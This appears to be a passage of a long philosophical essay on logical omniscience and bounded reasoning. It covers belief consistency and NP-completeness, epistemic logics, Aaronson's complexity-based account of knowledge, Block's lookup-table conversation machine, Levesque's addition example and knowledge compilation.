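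The man below the dam could express his beliefs about the rain and the dam in Horn clauses. A detective could not use them to say that either the butler or the gardener did it, because Horn clauses cannot leave open which of two possibilities is true. Another easy language allows this, but each of its clauses can join only two atomic sentences or their denials. Dantas uses this language to show how much the choice of method can matter. A truth table for it takes exponential time, while a method Krom published in 1967 takes polynomial time.

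When clauses can have three parts, checking them is NP-complete, but a truth table is still wasteful. In 1999 the computer scientist Uwe Schöning analysed a method that starts with a random row and finds a clause that the row makes false. It switches the truth value of one atomic sentence in that clause, then repeats this with another false clause. If it has not found a row that works after 3n switches, it starts again with a new random row. If some row makes every clause true, the method needs roughly (4/3)ⁿ starts to find it. For 140 atomic sentences this is about 3 × 10¹⁷ starts, which would take a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second hours or days, rather than the 10¹⁶ years a truth table would take. If the method finds no such row, the checker has strong evidence of a contradiction but no proof.

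So the difficulty begins somewhere above 140 atomic sentences. For 1,000, (4/3)ⁿ is about 10¹²⁵, and people have far more than 1,000 beliefs. Cherniak estimated, very roughly, that a human mind contains about three million items. About two million of these are memories of particular events, assuming a person learns something new every waking minute and forgets nine-tenths of it. If all these items depended on one another as they do in the hardest cases, no known method could check them for contradictions.

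NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and nobody knows how close ordinary beliefs come to it. But hard problems can look ordinary. Suppose someone believes that each of twelve letters is in one of eleven pigeonholes, and that no pigeonhole contains two letters. These beliefs need only 132 atomic sentences, one for each combination of a letter and a pigeonhole. Anyone who counts the letters and pigeonholes will see the contradiction without considering any way of arranging them. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that, for problems of this form, the kind of reasoning most solvers rely on needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeonholes. A solver with no separate way of counting therefore soon gets stuck as the numbers increase.

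### Whether to aim for full consistency

Even a reasoner that could check everything might have good reason to keep some inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a historian writes a book of 300 claims, with good evidence for each, and says in the preface that it no doubt contains at least one mistake. Each statement seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. If each claim has a 99 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 are true is only about 5 per cent, so the book very probably does contain a mistake.

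The philosopher Keith Lehrer advised people not to believe that some of their beliefs are false, because believing this guarantees that their beliefs are inconsistent. Cherniak replied that a person's beliefs are almost certainly inconsistent already, so adding one more that is very likely to be true does little harm. He pointed out that the number of beliefs matters. It would be absurd to make one claim and add that it is false, but sensible to say that there is a mistake somewhere among all one's beliefs.

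This is good advice for people, but limits on memory can't be the whole explanation. A reasoner that could check every row of the table might still have only 99 per cent reliable evidence for each claim, and would then face the same choice about what to say in the preface. *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* also distinguishes actual human thinkers from logically omniscient ones, and argues that the conflict between rationality and consistency is only apparent. The historian could also assign each claim a probability instead of believing it outright, though keeping many probabilities coherent is a lot of work too.

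Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, agreed that a rational person who can make mistakes should believe that at least one of their beliefs is false. Harman also warned against treating the rules of logic as instructions for what to believe. If someone believes p, and believes that if p then q, but q is absurd, they may do better to give up one of those two beliefs than to accept q. Even an acceptable conclusion may not be worth adding. A finite mind that filled itself with trivial consequences would have no room for anything else, and nobody needs to store the fact that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, because it follows obviously from other things they believe.

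Sometimes a person discovers a contradiction but can't tell which belief to drop. Harman thought it could then be right to live with the contradiction and try to keep it isolated, and that most ordinary people should treat many paradoxical arguments this way. This works well enough for a puzzle about infinity, but it would work poorly for the woman's two plans for the 14th, since she can fix the problem with one phone call and will let somebody down if she doesn't.

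Defenders of ideal standards can accept that nobody meets them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some compare the perfectly consistent reasoner to the frictionless surfaces of introductory physics, which leave out complications to give a clear starting point. A reflective adult comes closer to the ideal than a young child does because she compares more of her beliefs, and it seems fair to call her more rational for it. The philosopher Richard Foley, whom Dantas quotes, even said that it can be rational for a person to believe something they are incapable of believing.

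One objection is that physicists later put the friction back in and regard the result as an improvement, while many philosophers treat the ideal reasoner as a finished theory. Cherniak thought even the comparison with physics was too generous. Real gases often behave much as the ideal gas law predicts, but people don't come close to making every useful inference. He thought ideal rationality was often more like phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off.

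It is also unclear what coming closer to the ideal would involve. The historian could make her beliefs consistent by throwing out claims until she was certain of the few that remained, but she would then know very little history.

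## Knowing that 43 × 37 = 1591 but not the factors of 1591

Even a historian whose beliefs were all consistent could miss much of what follows from them. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave an example from arithmetic. Many people can confirm in their heads that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by working out (40 + 3) × (40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. Far fewer can quickly name the prime factors of 1591, although the same equation shows that they are 43 and 37.

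Stalnaker asked whether someone who can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 when shown it, but can't find the factors of 1591 on her own, knows what the factors are. It is odd to say she does when she can't name them, but if she doesn't, it is hard to say what information she lacks. In the model of knowledge that logicians usually start from, she could not be stuck in this way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) to argue that much of what we call knowledge consists in having a fast method for answering questions.

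### Why the standard model makes everyone omniscient

The model goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*. It describes what a person knows by listing the possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, that she has not ruled out. Someone who has no idea whether it is raining in Oslo considers some worlds possible in which it is and others in which it isn't. Logical omniscience then follows in two lines:

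- She knows p if p is true in every world she considers possible.
- If q follows from p, then q is also true in all those worlds, so she knows q.

In the possible-worlds model of knowledge, a person knows whatever is true in every world they consider possible. The truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world, so the model implies that everyone, even a toddler, knows all of them, including the factors of 1591.

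Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe a case where assuming that people know every logical truth leads to bad advice. Moriarty will set off a bomb in a few seconds unless Watson solves a hard logic puzzle, but Moriarty has carelessly left the solution on a note nearby. Watson should obviously look at the note. But standard decision theory, as people usually apply it, gives every logical truth a probability of 1. It therefore implies that Watson is already certain of the solution and that the small effort of looking would be wasted.

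Elga and Rayo explained why requiring people to believe the obvious consequences of their beliefs also commits them to consequences that are not obvious. Suppose Watson is never less confident of an obvious consequence than of the sentence it follows from. If each line of an argument A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ obviously follows from the one before, his confidence can't drop at any step, so he must be at least as confident of Aₙ as of A₁. But a long enough series of obvious steps can lead to a conclusion that is not obvious, as many proofs do.

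### Repairing the model

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) keeps Hintikka's model but uses it to describe a person's implicit beliefs, and offers a different logic for the explicit beliefs she actually holds. This makes the omniscience harmless, but all the hard questions are now about the logic of explicit belief.

Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, later graded explicit beliefs by the effort needed to reach them. Suppose a detective believes that either the butler or the gardener is the thief, and that either man would have needed the cellar key. At level 0 she can draw conclusions only from what is already settled, so she learns nothing new. At level 1 she can suppose that the butler did it, then suppose that he didn't, and see that the thief had the key in both cases. Level k allows k nested suppositions,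 which can mean working through 2ᵏ cases.

Awkwardly, two sentences with the same meaning can fall into different levels because of their wording. The logic also doesn't specify how much effort a question deserves, so the agent needs another way to decide that.

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added to Hintikka's definition the condition that a person must be aware of a sentence to know it. This works well for someone who has never heard of prime numbers, but the woman stuck on 1591 has all the concepts she needs. A modeller can leave "the prime factors of 1591 are 43 and 37" off the list of sentences she is aware of, but that records her failure without explaining it.

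Other logicians let people consider impossible worlds, where logic or arithmetic fails. If the woman has not ruled out a world in which 1591 is prime, she doesn't know that it has factors. But assigning probabilities to impossible worlds can break the laws of probability. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.7 to ordinary worlds and 0.3 to an impossible one in which 1591 both is and isn't prime. Then "1591 is not prime" has a probability of 1 and "1591 is prime" has a probability of 0.3, which add up to 1.3 instead of 1. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, showed that with impossible worlds, almost the only law that still holds is that each probability lies between 0 and 1. Awareness models keep the laws, but they always give logically equivalent sentences the same probability, even for someone who doesn't know that the sentences are equivalent.

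The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, objected that appealing to impossible worlds also misdescribes the mistake. Suppose a chess player makes a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. It is hard to say what impossible situation he had in mind. He knew that the opposing bishop could go to the fatal square and what each reply would allow. Anyone who explained the mistake to him would be telling him things he already knew.

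Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi included computation in the definition of knowledge in 1994. Their agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?", and she knows exactly the sentences for which it returns "yes". This suits applications such as cryptography, where an eavesdropper may have all the data and still be unable to factor a large number. But the model is only as informative as the algorithm it is given. It also handles the 1591 example less well than one might expect, because the woman can return "yes" to "the prime factors of 1591 are 43 and 37" by multiplying the two numbers, even though she has difficulty finding them when the question doesn't supply them.

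Without further restrictions, all these repairs allow too much. Halpern and Pucella pointed out that awareness, impossible worlds and algorithms can each represent a person who knows any finite list of sentences and nothing else. Such a person could know that it is cold and wet without knowing that it is cold. A modeller might as well write down the list, and Aaronson thought a bare list would not help explain how or why people know things.

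### Having a fact for one task and not for another

Stalnaker kept the possible worlds and gave a two-part reply. The first part is that people who seem ignorant of a mathematical truth are actually ignorant of what some sentence expresses. Schwarz compares this to someone in a T-shirt who is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but says she doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same temperature, so her ignorance is about how the Fahrenheit scale works.

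Stalnaker recognised that this account is incomplete. A student may know that certain axioms express truths and that certain rules lead only from truths to truths. It follows that every theorem expresses a truth, so if she knew everything that followed from her knowledge, she would know this about every theorem. Stalnaker therefore added that a mind can be fragmented, with different bodies of belief guiding it in different situations.

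Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compared this to a phone book. In the early 1980s, hackers prized reverse phone books, which were ordered by number instead of by name. They contained the same information as ordinary phone books, but a hacker who had only a number could find its owner in seconds instead of reading through hundreds of pages.

People can often recall a fact easily when asked one question but struggle to recall it when asked another. Elga and Rayo imagined a man called Jack who can immediately say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but struggles when asked who lives in 23-H. They also asked whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers have to think about it, though they have known how to spell "dreamt" for years. If a friend had told them that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have said they already knew that.

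Elga and Rayo represent such people with an access table, which pairs each kind of task with the information available for it. For the woman with the multiplication, part of the table might look like this:

| Task | Information available |
|---|---|
| Saying whether 43 × 37 = 1591 | 43 and 37 multiply to 1591 |
| Naming the prime factors of 1591 | nothing useful |

Cherniak's compartments separated one belief from another. An access table can also show that a single fact is available for one purpose but not for another. There is then no simple answer to whether she knows the factors, and we don't need one.

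In their decision theory, each row of the table has its own coherent probabilities, and a person should act on the row for the situation she is in. This also deals with the argument about obvious steps, because a new batch of obvious consequences becomes available each time her attention moves. She can follow a proof line by line without being certain of the last line from the start, and Watson can be unsure of the solution until he reads the note.

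How much this explains depends on how finely the table divides tasks. A table with a separate row for every possible question would merely list what the person does. Elga and Rayo want the rows to be fine enough to capture most of her rational behaviour but coarse enough to show a pattern in it.

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argued that a fragmented reasoner is still logically omniscient within each fragment. If the student has all the axioms and rules in one fragment, she knows every theorem in that fragment, however long its proof. Fragmentation can explain why she doesn't know a theorem only if her premises or rules are scattered across fragments, but a student with the whole list of axioms in front of her can still fail to see a theorem.

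Schwarz similarly objects that the theory doesn't explain why people can typically combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight. If eight facts are in the same fragment, the theory implies that a person can combine them all. If each is in its own fragment, it implies that the person can't combine any two. Neither case fits a chess player who can see one move ahead but not two. Schwarz thinks a better model would describe how people store information in various formats and convert it when they need it, though he isn't sure a simple model of this exists.

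### Knowing as having a fast method

Aaronson's proposal centres on the limits on computation. He starts with everyday uses of the word "know". Someone who asks whether you know Spanish, or the rules of bridge, wants to find out whether you can answer a large, perhaps unlimited, range of questions. Aaronson adds that you must be able to answer them in a reasonable time. On this view, knowing how to answer a family of questions is more basic than knowing that one sentence is true.

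Checking whether one number is the product of two others, such as whether 1591 is 43 × 37, takes about n² steps for n-digit numbers with the method children learn at school. The fastest method Aaronson cites for finding a number's prime factors takes a number of steps that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n, which eventually exceeds any polynomial in n. So it is unsurprising that someone can know how to do the first and not the second. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor quickly, so what an agent knows, in this sense, may depend on its hardware.

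The proposal also covers knowledge that a person can't put into words. A four-year-old would not understand the sentence "addition is commutative", but she won't try to make a stack of books taller by changing their order. Aaronson suggests that she has a method for accepting any particular case of x + y = y + x without looking at the numbers, but does not yet have one for sentences about all numbers.

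### A prime that nobody knows

Aaronson tested the idea on the phrase "largest known prime". In 2011 the record was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has about 13 million digits. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a volunteer computing project, had raised it by October 2024 to 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1, which has about 41 million. But anyone can apparently beat the record by writing:

p′ = the first prime larger than 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1

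This description picks out exactly one number, and that number is certainly prime. A search for it could take only so long, because a prime always lies between any whole number above 1 and its double. Still, no mathematician would say that p′ is a known prime.

Aaronson says we know a prime of the form 2ᵏ − 1 but not the next prime after it because we have a method that takes any k and produces the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. Nobody has a comparably fast method that provably finds the next prime. Being able to write out the digits is not quite the difference, since people would call 2ᵏ − 1 a known prime if they had a proof, even if no computer on Earth could store all its digits.

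This makes what we know depend on which theorems have been proved. Cramér's conjecture implies that the gap between neighbouring primes with n digits is never more than about n². If someone proved it, checking the numbers after 2ᵏ − 1 one at a time would provably be a polynomial method, and p′ would count as known before anyone had computed any of its digits. Even the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the primes are distributed, implies only a far weaker limit on the gap.

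Even if Cramér's conjecture is true, finding p′ would be a huge job. Primes of this size are on average about 94 million apart, and the special test that makes numbers like 2ᵏ − 1 relatively easy to check would not work on most of the candidates. Having a polynomial-time method for finding p′ is not quite the same as knowing p′, and I would not expect the record keepers to accept it on the basis of the theorem.

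### Cobham's rules

If knowledge consists of fast methods, omniscience might seem to return in a new form. A person who can do two things quickly can also do one after the other, and by combining methods in this way she might end up able to compute anything. Alan Cobham's work from 1965 shows why she wouldn't. Cobham described the functions a reasoner can compute quickly without mentioning machines or time limits. In the version Aaronson gives, they are the smallest collection that obeys five rules:

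1. It contains every constant function, and every function that is zero for all but finitely many inputs.
2. If it contains f and g, it contains the function that gives both results as a pair.
3. If it contains f and g, it contains the function that applies g and then f.
4. It contains some basic operations, such as adding, multiplying, counting the binary digits of a number, and reading or changing one of them. It also contains the "smash" function, which turns a number with n binary digits into 2 to the power of n².
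5. If it contains f, and f never makes a number longer, it contains the function that applies f to x repeatedly, as many times as the binary length of a second number k allows.

The smash function supplies values of k. For a number with n binary digits, it allows about n² repetitions, and using it twice allows about n⁴. No fixed number of uses gives 2ⁿ repetitions for every n. Raising one number to the power of another is not on the list, because writing down the result can take exponentially many digits.

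These rules produce exactly the functions that a computer can compute in polynomial time. An agent can therefore have every method that follows from the rules and still lack most methods. Cobham's rules keep the length of a computation within a polynomial limit, unlike the obvious steps in Watson's case, which could form a chain of any length.

### Noticing the final zero

One of Aaronson's three objections to his own proposal was that if an agent already has every fast method, it is unclear how she could learn a new one. He replied that she may be able to carry out a method without knowing that it solves her problem, but he did not give the further account of what people know about methods that this reply requires. He still counted the proposal as progress, since sometimes a person can't factor a large number because no fast method exists, not because she has overlooked one.

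It is also unclear which family a question belongs to. For example, "is 432,150 composite?" asks whether the number has factors other than itself and 1. People find this very hard when they treat it as a question about large numbers in general, but trivial when they treat it as one about large numbers ending in zero, which are all divisible by ten. Someone who notices the final zero will know the answer, but others probably won't. Aaronson concluded that to know the answer, a person must have a fast method for some family and recognise that the question belongs to it.

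Anyone who notices that 1591 is 1600 − 9, or 40² − 3², can reverse the mental multiplication and get (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 43 × 37, in seconds. So the lack of a fast general method for factoring doesn't fully explain why people get stuck on this number. Many of them know the rule about differences of squares but don't think to use it, much as Jack fails to think of Beatrice Ogden.

The remaining objection is that claims about polynomial growth concern ever larger questions, while people face particular ones. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes a fixed number of steps, so it counts as polynomial even though nobody can do it. Yet a patient person can factor 1591 by trying the primes in order until she reaches 37, the twelfth. Even a table of the factors of every number up to a million counts as a fast method under Cobham's first rule. Aaronson replies that growth rates are usually a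 good guide in practice, so we can rely on them until a particular case proves otherwise.

He concluded that complexity theory had not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, and he did not know whether a satisfying formal account of knowledge was even possible. He thought complexity theory did solve a limiting case, in which the questions grow without bound. Physicists are in a similar position with gravitational entropy, which they understand for black holes but not in general.

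### Making the evidence part of the claim

In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets use complexity to test other people's logics of knowledge. They ask whether some method can take any claim of the form "F is known" that is valid in a given logic and find a proof of F in time polynomial in the size of the claim. If no method can, the agents in that logic count as logically omniscient, because they have knowledge that they could not feasibly reach.

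The standard logics fail this test unless P equals NP. In these logics, "F is known" is only one symbol longer than F, so a method that passed the test would find a proof of any logical truth in time polynomial in the truth's length. We could then check whether a set of beliefs is consistent by using the method to look for a proof that they are not all true, which would solve satisfiability in polynomial time.

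Artemov and Kuznets then consider justification logics, in which a claim must include its evidence. It takes the form "t is a justification for F" instead of "F is known". If s justifies "if it rains, the dam will break" and t justifies "it is raining", then s · t justifies "the dam will break". The evidence grows with each step and records how the agent reached the conclusion. As long as the claim also lists the axioms behind the evidence, a checker can retrace the steps and recover a proof in polynomial time, so these logics pass the test.

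They pass the test partly because the claims are longer. A conclusion that takes a million steps to reach may need a justification with a million parts, and the test allows a correspondingly long time. This seems fair, since someone who can set out all her evidence has already done most of the reasoning. Artemov and Kuznets suggest using the ordinary "F is known" for what an agent could in principle come to know, and the version with evidence for what she actually knows. This is close to Levesque's distinction between implicit and explicit belief.

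The test does not require an agent to be able to find the evidence. Artemov and Kuznets note that it may be infeasible to work out a justification for F given F alone. If a woman says "1591 has two prime factors, namely 43 and 37", her listeners can check this in a minute, but she had to find the two numbers first.

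## A table that stores every answer

A lookup table pairs every possible question with its answer. A woman with a complete table of factors could look up 1591 and read off 43 and 37 without working them out. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked whether a machine could hold a sensible conversation by looking up its replies, and whether it would then be intelligent.

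### Aunt Bertha on tape

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined a machine that could pass this test for an hour. Its builders list every string of sentences that people could type in that time, and keep the strings in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might base them on what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would type.

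When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

Block thought this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of its builders must have already thought of it. He compared the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the excellent play they face isn't his own. Block thought the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come together by cosmic accident, without clever builders, because all it does is search a list.

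The machine could discuss the fire with the boy's father and give a good answer about the neighbour's lamp. The two answers would be separate entries on the tape, and neither would have helped produce the other. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Some critics think the machine's replies would reveal that it isn't intelligent. Levesque mentions an objection by Virginia Savova and Leonid Peshkin that nobody can fix sensible replies in advance, because they depend on a changing natural and social environment. Block answered a similar worry by saying that the builders could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. Hanoch Ben-Yami also argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

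### Finite, but too large to build

A person can type only finitely many different strings in an hour, so Block's list is finite. Block estimated its length from George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, which Block admitted was an arbitrary guess, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He also described a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. The number of conversations then depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, but it is still 10⁷⁵⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

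Aaronson described a much larger table. It lists every possible history of a conversation between two people and, next to each, what the second person would do next. People often decide within seconds that they are talking to a conscious being, so he generously assumed that nobody would need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits to be sure. The table therefore has about 2 to the power of 10²⁰ rows. Writing out that number at one digit a second would take almost a trillion years.

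Aaronson's argument depends only on the table being finite. He was replying to people such as the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that no computer could do what human mathematicians do. A computer could in principle store any finite table, so Penrose and others cannot say that passing Turing's test is flatly impossible for a computer. They have to argue that passing would take too much memory or time, and nobody knows how to prove that.

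Aaronson cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10¹²² bits on any observable process. Even if each history needed one bit of storage, a table of that size could cover all histories only up to about 405 bits long, because 2⁴⁰⁵ is about 10¹²². At roughly one bit per letter of English, 405 bits is about 80 words.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, did a similar calculation in seconds of speech. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that a store can hold one bit in every cube one Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) wide. A store as big as the universe would then cover less than 37 seconds of conversation. Making its radius ten times larger would add 0.6 seconds. Once Shieber allowed for the time signals take to cross the store, the limit fell to about 27 seconds. A spherical store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic trillion bits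 per cubic centimetre would cover less than six seconds.

Today's language models can talk for hours, and some of them fit in about a terabyte. A table of every possible conversation up to about nine words long would fill that space, so the models must be doing something other than looking up replies in such a table, however many facts they have memorised.

Block accepted that his machine might be physically impossible. He was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. A single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition, even if the counterexample requires infinitely divisible matter and electron-sized creatures to write the tape.

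Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, granted this but thought it made no practical difference. Since nobody could build the table, a judge who has a long conversation with a machine has overwhelming evidence that it isn't reading from one. Shieber claimed only to have answered Block, so some other argument might still show that passing the test is not enough for intelligence.

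### Adding twenty numbers

It is hard to say what a conversation program would contain instead of a table. So in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque considered addition, where most people already know the alternative to a table. He imagined that someone who can't add is in a room with a book. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to use the book to find the sums and pass them back.

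Book A is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The reader turns to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and after twenty steps finds the sum. The book has 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even if the universe had 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, Levesque's figure and far above the usual estimate, every atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ sums. He thought 10²⁰ entries was about the most anyone could store, but a book of that size would have only a 10⁻¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the sum of a random list.

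Book B is the size of a pamphlet. In slightly simpler words, it has four instructions:

1. To combine two digits, look them up in a 10 × 10 table.
2. To combine a digit with a three-digit total, use the table on the last digits, then carry to the left.
3. To deal with a column, start with whatever you carried into it and combine its twenty digits with the total one at a time.
4. Start with the rightmost column. Write down the last digit of its total, carry the rest into the next column and move left.

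Adding twenty ten-digit numbers this way takes 600 lookups in a table with 100 entries. Levesque held that someone who memorised Book A would not be adding, while someone who memorised Book B would have learned to add.

Levesque looked for a procedure that extends easily to other cases, so even one that uses a huge table can count as adding. A small change to Book B lets it handle thirty numbers, but Book A would need a whole new table. Suppose the person has a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and uses it to go through the list one number at a time. Levesque counted this as adding in base ten billion instead of base ten. But if the task were to add only two numbers, and the person read the answer off the device in one step, he would not call it adding.

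A method can include a table. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) gives the example of a child multiplying 771 × 81, who knows 7 × 8 by heart but has to work out the rest. In *Artificial Addition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people who have never discovered how addition works. Their experts build calculators by typing in one sum after another.

### What a short program must contain

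Levesque concluded that the only way to produce all these sums is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. He did not prove this, but a counting argument supports part of it. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, and far more ways to fill in Book A. So for almost every way of filling it in, no short program gives the same answers. If a pamphlet can replace the book, the answers must follow a pattern that the pamphlet's method uses.

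A short program can still contain little worth calling a concept. One short program for perfect chess tries every continuation to the end of the game and picks the best move. It contains the rules but no concept of a weak king or a trapped bishop, and choosing its first move would take longer than the lifetime of the stars. The argument therefore works only for a program that is both short and fast. To avoid trying everything, such a program usually has to treat many positions alike, and whatever lets it do this works much like a concept. Block quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, as saying that the task of intelligence is to avert this explosion of search.

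Aaronson describes how critics of the philosopher John Searle applied the same reasoning to conversation. They said we would have to suppose that a compact, efficient program represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason in order to explain how it could talk as well as a person.

In 1980 Searle argued that no behaviour would be enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with a book that told him, in English, how to answer messages in Chinese. People outside took his answers for a native speaker's, though he did not understand a word of Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he concluded that computers only manipulate symbols by syntactic rules and do not understand what the symbols mean. Some critics replied that the room as a whole, including the book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the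 book, throw it away and still not understand Chinese.

Levesque thought the book's contents determined whether Searle would learn Chinese by memorising it. Searle would learn none from a lookup table, but such a table could not exist. If the book taught him to translate the messages into English, he would learn Chinese. Searle's argument needs a book that could exist and that gives the right replies without teaching its reader Chinese. Levesque found no equivalent book for adding twenty numbers, and doubted that there was one for Chinese.

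Levesque's example also helps Searle, however. As Levesque recognised, Book B does not have to mention numbers. If unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, a person could learn the whole procedure without finding out that the results were sums. They would know how to add in Levesque's sense, but they couldn't explain why anyone carries a digit or use the procedure to work out how many chairs two school classes need. Their success is good evidence that they have a method, but much weaker evidence that they know what the method is about.

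Block described another machine that avoids exponential growth. It predicts what a philosopher would type by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. To continue for another hour, it only has to keep solving the same equations. Block thought it was arguably not intelligent, because it would compute trajectories instead of doing philosophy. He later told Shieber that his claims about simulations of people went too far.

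Aaronson found the argument from compact programs extremely interesting but was reluctant to endorse it. If a table and a compact program behaved identically, the argument would imply that only the program was conscious or intelligent, because its size was polynomial. Block also pointed out that human thinking may only postpone exponential growth for long enough to be useful, so people might not count as intelligent if intelligence required avoiding that growth altogether.

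It seems safer to treat a machine's size and speed as evidence. They can rule out the giant table and show that the machine has some general method, but they don't settle whether having that method amounts to understanding.

### Understanding as compression

Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, argues that to understand something is to compress information about it in a mentally useful way. The person who understands has a small representation, which he calls a kernel, and can use it to generate the information she needs. For example, a student who understands falling objects remembers that a dropped object falls ½gt² metres in t seconds, where g is about 9.8, and works out the distance for any given time instead of memorising a table.

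This fits the father's understanding of the house fire quite well. A few facts about currents, sparks and timber let him answer many questions he has never considered. *Compressing Graphs* proposes that what people grasp has the form of a compressible graph. This proposal combines Wilkenfeld's idea with the view that understanding depends on how facts relate to one another.

A compressed file can contain a whole encyclopedia in a fraction of the space, but nobody can learn anything by looking at it. A reader who unpacks the file gets every article back and understands no more than before. Wilkenfeld's definition excludes the file because it requires that the information be mentally useful and that the person be able to use it. The definition then depends largely on that ability, which reopens the old dispute about whether understanding consists of abilities.

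The shortest representation may also be the hardest to use. "The first prime larger than 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1" fits on one line, but nobody can write out the number it describes. All of Euclid's geometry follows from a page or so of axioms, yet a student who has memorised only the axioms knows hardly any geometry. Someone who understands geometry well remembers many theorems that she could derive if she had to. Even the 10 × 10 table in Book B could be left out to save space, because the reader could count on his fingers, but he would take longer.

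### Working out the answers in advance

A reasoner can go further than storing a few worked-out answers. In knowledge compilation, it rewrites a body of knowledge so that it can answer later questions quickly. The rewriting can be slow because it happens only once, but the result has to fit in memory.

In the early 1990s Bart Selman and Henry Kautz proposed compiling knowledge into Horn clauses, which are quick to check but can't express everything. They therefore used two approximations, one logically weaker than the original knowledge and one stronger. The reasoner answers yes if a conclusion follows from the weaker version, because it must then follow from the original too, and no if it doesn't follow even from the stronger version, which implies everything the original does. In the remaining cases the reasoner can admit that it doesn't know, or go back to the original and reason slowly.

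One of their examples, from 1992, starts with these four statements:

- Anyone who is a computer scientist, a philosopher and a psychologist is a cognitive scientist.
- Anyone who reads McCarthy is a computer scientist or a cognitive scientist.
- Anyone who reads Dennett is a philosopher or a cognitive scientist.
- Anyone who reads Kosslyn is a psychologist or a cognitive scientist.

It follows that someone who reads all three authors is a cognitive scientist, and so is a philosopher who reads McCarthy and Kosslyn. For each field, a person can belong to it or read its author, so the weaker Horn version needs 2³ = 8 rules, one for each combination. With 30 fields, it would need more than a billion rules.

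Kautz and Selman shortened this list by inventing the concept of a buff. A computer science buff is anyone who is a computer scientist or reads McCarthy, and buffs in the other fields are defined similarly. Each kind of buff needs only two rules, and one more rule makes anyone who is a buff of every kind a cognitive scientist. For 30 fields, that makes 61 rules, all of them Horn clauses.

They also proved that some bodies of knowledge have no short version of this kind unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. The reason is easiest to see with 140 atomic sentences again. Joining three of these sentences or their denials with "or" gives 3,580,640 different clauses. Suppose someone gives each clause its own switch and writes a rule book that contains, for each switch, the rule "if this switch is on, its clause is true".

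A reasoner can find out whether some of these clauses conflict by checking whether the rule book allows all their switches to be on together. If a rewritten rule book let the reasoner answer every such question quickly, the reasoner could use it to solve every consistency problem of this type for 140 atomic sentences quickly. A full lookup table would also do this, but it would need a row for every set of switches, or 2 to the power of 3,580,640 rows.

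If a short rewritten rule book existed for every number of atomic sentences, each one would serve as a crib sheet for satisfiability problems of that size. Complexity theorists generally expect that no such crib sheets exist. This conjecture is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, and if it were false, many classes of problems that they believe to be different would be the same. So even unlimited time to prepare would probably not make every later question easy.

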